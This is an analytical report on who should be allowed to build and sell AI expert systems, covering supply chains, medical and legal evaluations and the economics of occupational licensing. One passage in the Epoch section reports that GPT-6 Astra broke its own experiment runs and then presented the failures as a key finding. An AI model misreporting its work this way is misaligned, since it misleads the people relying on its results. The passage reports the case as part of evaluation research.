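# Who may build and sell AI experts, and which kinds of AI expert should be allowed

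## What is an AI expert, and where can permission be required?

An AI expert, or domain-expert AI system, is an AI system that does the work of a trained specialist in some field. It may suggest a diagnosis, draft a contract, design a protein or find a weak point in a company's network. Some can do only one job, while others are general-purpose models that a company or user applies to one field. Leading general-purpose systems already pass licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

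A licence is permission from an authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and the authority can withdraw it. A system does not get a licence just by passing the exam. Governments require doctors and lawyers to have one because incompetent practitioners can harm their patients or clients. Governments also restrict access to dangerous pathogens and explosives, but there the worry is that someone competent might get hold of them and intend harm. Software that does expert work raises both worries, sometimes in the same product.

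### Expertise and its scarcity

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the labour economist David Autor (2024) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires. It earns a premium only if the task needs it and few people have it. In his example, air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make fast, life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions, yet in 2022 the median controller in the United States earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Controllers need years of education and apprenticeship, while most states require no formal training for guards. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) reduce the economic meaning to two conditions, that the goal has market value and that the expertise is scarce.

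AI affects how scarce expertise is. Autor and Thompson point out that expertise is also a barrier to entry, since people who lack it cannot do the job, and their figures for American clerks from 1980 to 2018 show what happens when machines change how much expertise a job requires. Computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and left the harder part. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work. Their number grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay, measured the same way, fell from about $14.30 to $12.43. So a machine that takes over the expert part of a task opens the task to people who could not do it before. This is why an AI doctor appeals to a patient who cannot get an appointment, and why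 an AI chemist appeals to someone who wants to make a poison but lacks the training.

### Three kinds of AI expert

For decades computers could do little of this work, because much of an expert's judgment is tacit, meaning that experts cannot spell out the rules they follow. The builders of rule-based expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s still tried to write specialists' knowledge down as if–then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the early 1970s, chose antibiotics for severe infections. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, picked the components for customers' computer orders. It grew to about 2,500 rules and had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. Such a program can do only what its rules cover, and an inspector can read those rules.

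Specialised models learn from the data of one field instead. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" for models that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents. Examples are RFDiffusion, from academia, and ProGen2, from industry. Developers have often published these tools for anyone to use. The users tend to be scientists already, since a protein design is of little use to someone who cannot make the protein.

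The third kind is a general-purpose model that somebody sells or configures as a specialist. A company may train the model further on examples from the field, connect it to the right documents and tools, or just give it instructions. A user may also type a medical question into an ordinary chatbot, which nobody built as an AI doctor. This makes the third kind by far the hardest to regulate by field. MYCIN's makers decided everything the program would contain, but a legal assistant made from a general-purpose model retains whatever the base model learned about chemistry or software flaws, unless somebody removed or blocked it.

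### One product from training to use

In August 2026, the San Francisco company Harvey launched Harvey Tenet, a model for legal work. It is a good product to follow because a different company acts at almost every step.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, is the developer because it trained Kimi K3, the underlying general-purpose model. The first and most expensive stage of development is pre-training, in which a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

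Moonshot then published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is called an open-weight model. Under a clause in Moonshot's terms, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a business that offers models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months.

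Harvey says it then adapted Kimi K3 into Tenet by post-training it, together with the AI company Fireworks, for legal tasks with many steps. Post-training means showing a finished model further examples from the field, or rewarding its good outputs and penalising its bad ones. This took about 150 Nvidia chips and two months, according to 凤凰网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays Harvey's statement. Human specialists often help at this stage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers, other domain experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for CoCounsel, a competing legal assistant.

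Harvey is also the provider, the company that offers the AI expert to users. It sells a system made up of a model, an interface, document handling, filters and other parts. ChatGPT is likewise a system, and GPT-5 is one of the models inside it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in revenue across all its products. The user is a lawyer, who supplies the documents, reads the draft and puts their name on it, and the client bears the consequences.

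The chain can also start with a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey for years routed its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It still uses OpenAI's, and OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes lawyers drafting with that model through Harvey. A firm that wants to adapt a closed model uploads its data to the developer's computers, pays for the training there, and pays again for each use. OpenAI can therefore shut off a customer that misbehaves, whereas Moonshot's recourse is to take the customer to court.

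When so many parties contribute to a product, it becomes unclear who is responsible for what. Users know best what they will do with a system but may not know of flaws introduced earlier in the supply chain, and no single entity controls the whole chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) stresses. One company can also hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model supplier and a chatbot operator. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by attaching duties to roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who put a system to use. A company can also change roles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the Act, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider.

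### Cheap copies

Almost all the cost of an AI expert comes before the first customer. Pre-training on 20,000 chips, which is toward the low end of the usual range, takes more than 130 times as many chips as Harvey needed to turn Kimi K3 into a legal specialist. The finished expert is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Running it costs a little more. Fireworks AI puts the cost of Tenet at $5.92 per task on a benchmark of legal work, compared with $5.62 for the unadapted Kimi K3, and Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks. Competition also keeps the price down. By late July 2026, seven companies were offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same $3 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

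Training a second surgeon costs about as much as training the first. By contrast, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that the marginal cost of competent-looking judgment is approaching zero, and that checking it has become the scarce thing. Judgment that looks competent may be wrong, and every copy of a model has the same errors in its weights. Few enough companies can train a leading model from scratch that a regulator could know them by name. Far more firms can adapt one, and even more people can run a copy.

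### Where an authority can demand permission

There are six points along the chain at which the law could say "not without approval".

1. Training. A developer would need a licence before making a model above some size or level of ability. There would be few applicants, but nobody can say for certain at that stage what the model will be able to do, let alone who will use it for what.
2. Publishing the weights. This is the last moment at which refusal has much force. Nobody can recall open weights once they are out, and users can strip the safeguards from them more easily.
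3. Selling. The provider would need approval for a product before offering it, as a drug company does for a medicine. The intended use is known by then, so a test can be specific. Some defects are hard to fix this late, though. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the developer can block prohibited content more reliably in the model itself than dozens of downstream companies can with overlapping safeguards.
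4. Using a professional title. DoNotPay marketed its service as the "world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise. A rule about titles would stop the marketing and leave the software on sale under a humbler name.
5. Acting without human sign-off. It still takes a licensed physician to prescribe, a licensed attorney to appear in court and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, Lovén observes, even when a model did much of the thinking. Exceptions have begun, among them Utah's permission for an AI system to renew some prescriptions.
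6. Being a customer. Here the buyer has to qualify. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos, which only approved organisations can get, while the same model with stronger safeguards is on general sale as Claude Fable.

Companies, as well as governments, can require permission at these points. Anthropic chooses Mythos's customers itself, and Moonshot's clause requires large hosting businesses to get the company's permission. Companies can drop such conditions when they please, whereas a legal licensing requirement binds every competitor, and the licence comes from somebody who is not selling the product.

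### Bad advice and misuse

Which of the six points matters depends on which risk one is worried about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates risks from "malfunctions" from risks from "malicious use". This distinction matters for AI experts because a bad expert harms the person who relies on it, while a good expert can harm third parties if its customer is malicious.

The first risk is bad advice, such as the wrong antibiotic for meningitis. The patient may die, and neither the patient nor a doctor with little experience of the disease is well placed to spot the mistake beforehand. Qian and colleagues point out that buyers of AI products similarly cannot easily predict how often a system will make things up. Somebody competent has to check on their behalf. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) showed early on how to do this. They took ten difficult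 meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists and 30% for the student.

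Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the program worked from written summaries that a physician had prepared, which is easier than working on a ward. But the design is still sound. No faculty member scored above 62.5%, because good specialists disagree about hard cases, so every doctor in the study would fail a test that required perfect answers. The test can establish whether the software does at least as well as the people it would assist or replace. Where the concern is bad advice, an authority would want this sort of evidence before allowing a product onto the market.

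Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a program for helping chemists discover drugs could also generate blueprints for plausible new toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons, as Sandbrink recounts. The program had not malfunctioned, and it might have scored very well in a blinded comparison with human chemists. The better such a tool is, the more it endangers potential victims, who neither bought it nor relied on its advice. Until now, the scarcity of expertise has given such people some protection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons under a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, and Sandbrink attributes part of its failure to gaps in that scientist's knowledge and laboratory skill. Controlling who gets the tool, or whether anybody does, helps reduce this danger, while testing the tool's quality does not.

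The two remedies can conflict. Quality control requires a system to score above a threshold, while danger control requires it to score below one unless its users have been vetted, so the same chemistry score may help a product at one office and hurt it at another. Sandbrink noticed an example in 2023. Developers were working hard to remove made-up answers, which make a language model less useful to honest users but may also mislead a would-be poisoner.

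The customer's aim distinguishes the two kinds of harm better than whether the victim is a customer or a bystander. One kind occurs when the expert fails a customer who wants the work to come out well, and the other when it succeeds in helping a customer hurt someone. Bystanders can suffer from the expert's failures too, as when a bad engineering program causes a bridge to collapse on people who had never heard of the program. A general-purpose model can do both kinds of harm, for different users.

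The first decision is who may build and sell AI experts, and what they must prove, and to whom, before they do. The second is which kinds of AI expert may be built at all, and whether some kinds of expertise should stay off the open market however well the software performs.

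## What do cheap AI experts offer, and how good is their work?

One argument for letting almost anyone sell AI experts is that many people have no human expert to turn to. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States, found in its 2022 justice gap study that low-income Americans got no legal help, or too little, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. Typical problems are evictions, debts and lost benefits. The share was 86% in the corporation's 2017 study. In medicine, the World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

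More than 40 million people already ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026).

An AI doctor can help someone who has no doctor, even if it is worse than a human one, as long as it is better than what that person would otherwise rely on, which may be a web search, a relative's opinion or nothing. The total benefit of access is the number of people who would use the system multiplied by how much better they would fare, on average, than with that alternative. Most published studies don't measure this. They usually compare the software with professionals or with the pass mark of an exam.

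### What the models do on their own

Some of the best medical results so far come from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in *Science*. In this system, several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose the next test. Microsoft tried it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system being evaluated got a short summary of each case and had to request any further findings from a separate model that held the case file. Each test ordered added to a running bill.

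MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. Generalist physicians got 22% right from memory and 36% with textbooks and web search, as 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news story. On American emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The story also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that generalists are the wrong comparison, because hospitals give cases as hard as the journal's to specialists or teams. This is a fair objection to calling the system superhuman, but it matters less for access, since a patient far from any specialist would have trouble seeing even a generalist.

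A more serious limitation is that the comparison used patient files instead of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another favourable comparison, whose researchers stress that their model worked from text alone, while clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who had no part in that work, thought the technology "possibly ready for prime time" and saw the open question as how to fit it into clinical work so that it improves care. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

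Results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. In Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham report that chatbots are weak at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, which a paying customer would normally have on. Because the same model can pass in one configuration and fail in another, an authority's approval of a model would mean very little unless it specified the configuration.

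Outside medicine, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the output against the standards it applies to employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the best models averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that a busy client could easily miss.

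Three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard. Two of them top Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a regulator who licensed by benchmark would have approved those two first.

Such results go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI system completes well enough for a paying client to accept. The best system completed 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

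### Members of the public and a chatbot

Much of a model's medical knowledge can fail to reach the patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults to act out medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge.

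When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

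In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So the rate of right answers had already fallen by about 26 percentage points by the time the models' answers reached the screen, and it fell by at least 34 more afterwards.

The first loss came largely from what people left out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but omitted details such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the full facts pointed to gallstones.

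The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

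The participants were not ill, which could bias the result in either direction. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts and has good reason to mention it, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. A bigger problem is that the data are from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will do any better.

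Evidence on newer models is mixed, and much of it comes from tests without human users. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI did better on computer-based biology tasks than a control group without it. This is more encouraging than the Oxford result. But on many of the benchmarks, the novices with AI did worse than the models alone, perhaps partly because they relied on the models too little. They were also given set questions, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms are worth mentioning.

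Newer models are not clearly better than older ones at the narrower task of deciding how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, got 78% right, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer models. In tests described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong advice on identical input in 42% of cases. Models both overestimate and underestimate urgency. HealthCapital complains that they recommend much the same thing to nearly everyone, which gives people no guidance, while a *Nature Medicine* study summarised by Advisory Board found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated more than half of the emergencies it was given. Asking the same question several times and combining the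 answers helps, but few worried people will think of doing that.

### The same model in a clinic

GPT-4o didn't help the Oxford volunteers, but it seems to have helped clinicians in Nairobi. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, reported on 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o tool called AI Consult, and others did not. The tool read the patient's record as clinicians filled it in, so they didn't have to think of a question. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians had to look at the warning if the signal was red. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

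OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study. Patients in the AI group were not significantly more likely to say they felt better afterwards. But the study compared ordinary clinicians with the tool to ordinary clinicians without it, which is the comparison that matters for access.

Professional training doesn't guarantee that people work well with AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only slightly. In both, the software alone did better than the doctors using it. Doctors can also trust AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each made 16 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help, without knowing that the researchers had included cases where the model was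 wrong. Their accuracy rose overall, but they tended to repeat the model's mistakes.

Benchmarks, trials with professionals and trials with the public measure different things. On a benchmark, the examiner chooses the relevant facts in advance, and the test ends when the model answers. Professionals know which facts to supply, so the result depends mainly on whether they overrule the model when they should. Members of the public have to choose the facts, judge the answer and act on it, without training in any of these.

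Judging an AI expert's answer may be the hardest part of using one. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three systems about equally highly. The laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete. Fifteen raters is very few, but if the pattern holds, customers will not drive bad medical software off the market, because they can't tell which products are better.

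Exam questions and simulated patients are poor substitutes for a trial with real users. In some of Bean and colleagues' scenarios, a model scored above 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

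### Who will check the machines

Cheap AI experts may cause a shortage of human experts that takes decades to appear. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, treats a profession's deep expertise as a shared resource that every employer draws on and none has much reason to replenish. Firms used to train beginners almost by accident, because somebody had to do the routine work. If AI does that work, a firm can save the junior salaries and hire experienced people whom other firms trained. Once most firms do this, the supply of experienced people shrinks. The problem is hard to see at first because the experienced staff available now began their careers years ago. Lovett estimates that a firm that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 would contribute to a shortage only between 2030 and 2045.

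This matters for deciding which AI experts to allow, because most schemes for supervising them assume that a competent human can check their output. Lovett argues that people can learn to catch obvious errors just by working with AI, but that they need knowledge gained from doing the work unaided to spot plausible errors.

Lovett acknowledges that nobody has yet observed the exhaustion of a whole profession's expertise, which is a prediction from narrower findings. Endoscopists who had adopted AI detection systems became less accurate without them, and people who trained with AI help did no better than others once they lost it. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16% relative to less exposed work between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. Other evidence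 counts against the prediction. Generative AI had no effect on Danish workers' earnings or recorded hours in its first two years, and some ways of working with AI have improved clinicians' accuracy. The argument also assumes that AI will keep needing human checks. Lovett concedes that if AI became fully reliable, the problem would be lost jobs instead.

In the working paper *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that AI could let more workers take on decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. He says this is attainable, but doesn't forecast it. Two academics at Queen's University in Canada object in *The AI Expertise Paradox* (Issues in Science and Technology) that tools which help novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts, because novices who use them skip the struggle that teaches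 judgment. They propose in-person exams and oral defences rather than keeping the tools away from beginners.

The two sides are closer than they look. Autor thinks workers need "foundational training" before they use AI, and he compares the technology to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer time but may well injure a hobbyist. The results from Nairobi and Oxford fit that comparison fairly well. His argument makes a good case for letting nurses or paralegals do more with AI, but a weaker case for selling the same tools to everybody. It also leaves open where the foundational training will come from if employers stop hiring beginners. Licensing may help. Lovett expects medicine and engineering to lose expertise more slowly than software or financial analysis, partly because the law requires supervised practice in the first two fields. A government that relaxed such requirements to make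 room for AI would remove one of the few remaining obligations to train people.

### What a refusal would cost

On this evidence, the harm done by refusing to allow an AI expert depends heavily on who would have used it. Without a tool like AI Consult, Penda's clinics would have made more wrong diagnoses and given more wrong treatments, and the patients would never have known. The Oxford volunteers would have lost nothing measurable without the 2024 chatbots, since those who didn't use them did at least as well. Refusing to allow MAI-DxO could do very large harm, but until the Boston study's results are out, nobody knows how close it would come to its 83% score on a hospital ward.

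Blocking a dedicated medical product also achieves little if general chatbots stay on sale, because many patients will ask a chatbot instead, and nobody has tested those for the purpose. A refusal also does more harm over time if the models keep improving and the rule doesn't change. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. An authority that relied on such trials without setting a review date would be rejecting products because of results from models that are no longer sold.

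## Why do societies license human experts, and do the reasons apply to software?

Governments barred unlicensed people from some jobs long before anyone offered a machine as a substitute. Shortly after the Second World War, about 4.5% of American workers needed a licence for their job, and by 2015 a quarter did, according to IZA World of Labor's *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, a review by the economist Morris Kleiner. Economists disagree about how much the public gains from licensing. Their arguments also rest on facts about people that don't hold for software, such as how few clients one person can serve.

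### Buyers who cannot judge what they buy

The usual economic case for licensing goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). In most markets, a customer who gets a bad product learns from it and shops elsewhere. But severe illness gives a patient few chances to learn, and recovery is so unpredictable that a patient who gets worse can't tell whether the doctor was at fault. Patients can't easily judge a doctor beforehand either, because a doctor mostly sells information, and a patient who knew enough to value that information would already have it.

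Patients therefore have to trust their doctors, and Arrow saw entry requirements as society's way of making that trust more reasonable. He noted that a government can license an occupation and exclude anyone without a license, certify qualified practitioners but let others work too, or leave the choice to consumers. The best option depends on how hard it is for consumers to choose and how much damage a bad choice does.

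Good sellers can also leave a market when buyers can't judge quality, as George Akerlof showed with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a town has equal numbers of good, middling and bad contract lawyers. If clients could tell them apart, they would pay $300 for a good lawyer's review of a contract, $200 for a middling lawyer's and $100 for a bad one's. The lawyers could earn less than that, $220, $160 and $60, by spending the same hours on other work. But clients can't tell them apart, so they will pay only $200, the value of an average review. The good lawyers leave for other work, which pays them $220. An average review is then worth $150, so the middling lawyers leave too, and only the bad ones remain.

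In Akerlof's own example, the market disappears. Owners value their cars at anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at 1.5 times what its owner does. At a price *p*, only owners who value their car below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. This is below the price at any *p*, so nobody buys.

An exam can bring the good sellers back. If only the bad lawyers fail it, the town can ban everyone who fails. Clients will then pay $250, the average for the other two kinds, and both will stay. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that minimum standards can make a market with badly informed buyers work better, though they are generally not the ideal remedy. He also concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger reworked the analysis in a working paper for the US Federal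 Trade Commission and found that a minimum standard may or may not be socially desirable, so on his account buyers' ignorance alone doesn't justify a licence.

### The case against licences

Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, opposed licensing even for doctors. He distinguished it from registration, which only requires practitioners to put their names on a list, and from certification, which reserves a title for people who pass a test but lets anyone do the work. In most American states at the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. Friedman argued that if the problem is customers' ignorance, certification gives them the information they need, and they can still hire someone cheaper who isn't certified.

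The town's lawyers illustrate both Friedman's point and Leland's. For one lawyer of each kind, the value created is what the reviews are worth to clients minus what the lawyers could have earned elsewhere.

| Rule | Who practises | Price of a review | Value created | Gain to a good lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Bad only | $100 | $40 | $0 |
| Licence that bad lawyers can't get | Good and middling | $250 | $120 | $30 |
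| Licence that only good lawyers can get | Good only | $300 | $80 | $80 |
| Certificate that bad lawyers can't get | All | $250 certified, $100 uncertified | $160 | $30 |

The town does best under the certificate because clients who want a $100 review can still buy one. But good lawyers earn most under the strict licence, which would leave the town worse off than the looser one. They would probably defend the strict licence on grounds of quality. Friedman recounts a meeting at which a colleague asked whether carmakers should be barred from making anything below Cadillac standard. A lawyer in the audience approved of the comparison and said the country couldn't afford anything but Cadillac lawyers.

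Friedman did see one argument for licensing that certification doesn't address. An incompetent doctor may start an epidemic among people who never chose that doctor, and letting patients check for a certificate doesn't protect those people.

Much of the later evidence supports the critics. Kleiner's review reports that licensing raises hourly pay by 8% to 15% in occupations that every American state licenses, and that licensing-related practices raise prices by 5% to 33%, depending on the occupation and place. Where states restricted what nurse practitioners could do without a physician's supervision, a routine child health exam cost 10% more, and the restrictions had no effect on child mortality or malpractice premiums. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied an online platform for home improvements and found that customers responded more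 to reviews than to licences, and that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that licensing destroys 12% of the value an occupation creates for its workers and customers together. Licensing raises prices, but customers do seem to value it, since their greater willingness to pay offsets 80% of the increase. In the theoretical model in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2018), even regulation that drives out charlatans leaves consumers worse off, because the remaining sellers face less competition.

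This evidence is weakest for the occupations that matter most here. Kleiner and Soltas compare states that license an occupation with states that don't, which can't be done for surgeons because every state licenses them. Customer satisfaction is also a poor measure when customers can't recognise bad advice. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides a better test, because American states and towns began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by 7% to 8%. So the case for licensing looks reasonable where mistakes can kill and customers can't foresee them, but weak for occupations such as upholstery.

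### Boards run by the profession

In the United States, members of a licensed occupation usually control its licensing board. Friedman cites a finding from the 1950s that 75% of licensing boards consisted entirely of practitioners. He thought this almost unavoidable, because barbers care intensely about the rules for barbers while their customers hardly think about them. After Hitler took power in 1933, many doctors fled Germany and Austria, but the American medical profession tightened its requirements for foreigners, and the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the five years after 1933 than in the five years before.

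The US Supreme Court ruled on such a board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. When other businesses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and their suppliers to stop. It argued that it was exempt from antitrust law because it was an arm of the state. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

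At least one such board has already required a licence for selling software. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor who sat in on board meetings for a book on licensing, describes the case in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). A programmer in Tennessee sold schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people who shouldn't be on the premises. The state's board of alarm installers decided this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. The programmer says getting one would have taken months, and that competitors caught up in that time and the business failed.

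Allensworth says board members know their profession very well but know little about the effects of regulation. She doesn't accuse them of bad faith. With legal chatbots, she sees both a real concern that clients will get bad advice and lawyers' fear of losing business. A board of lawyers asked to rule on such a product would find it hard to separate the two concerns.

Leaving the professionals out would be a mistake, though, because somebody has to recognise a wrong answer. An authority could have practitioners grade answers without knowing which came from software, as in the blinded MYCIN evaluation, so that they couldn't favour their colleagues. It could let people with no stake in the profession's income set the pass mark.

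### Examining a system

Arrow's main reason for licensing doctors, that patients have trouble judging them, also applies to software. Laypeople gave three chatbots nearly identical ratings, which suggests that patients are no better at judging a chatbot than at judging a doctor.

Akerlof's argument needs some adjustment for AI. A good lawyer leaves the market when the same hours would earn more elsewhere. A company with a good finished model has no such reason to withdraw it, because extra copies are so cheap. But if customers can't judge quality and so won't pay extra for it, the company has less reason to build the next good model. Quality would then stagnate, but the market wouldn't empty as it did in Akerlof's car example.

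Software tests can also serve more people and cover more cases than exams for human experts. Friedman pointed out that the cost of certifying something hardly depends on how many people use the information. Everyone who uses a copy of a model can rely on the same test results, whereas a surgeon's exam results help only the patients of that surgeon. If a system makes no serious errors on 300 randomly chosen cases, an examiner can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below 1%. With no serious errors on 30,000 cases, more than any human candidate could complete in an exam, the bound falls to 0.01%.

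These figures hold only if patients in practice resemble the cases in the test, and if the developer hasn't trained the model on the answers. Human licensing exams have a related weakness. Kleiner notes that relatively little research has examined whether people who do well in them go on to provide better service, and the Oxford study gave the same warning about software.

A human licence also depends on the holder staying roughly the same. Arrow credits the economist Reuben Kessel with observing that licences guarantee only a doctor's training, not that the doctor keeps up as medicine changes. That is tolerable because doctors change slowly and mostly learn from experience. A software company can replace the model inside a product overnight and keep the same name. An approval would therefore have to cover a particular version and lapse when the company changed it. This need not be a great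 burden if the test is automated, because re-running it takes hours. But if every update required a new trial with patients, the public would be stuck with old versions for months.

Licensing AI experts would largely avoid the biggest drawback of licensing human ones. When a board turns away a competent doctor, the public loses all the appointments that doctor would have offered. If an authority approved only two AI doctors, each could still see every patient in the country. But with no other rivals, the two companies selling them could charge what they liked and neglect improvements. An expensive test could cause this even if it were fair, because small companies couldn't afford to take it.

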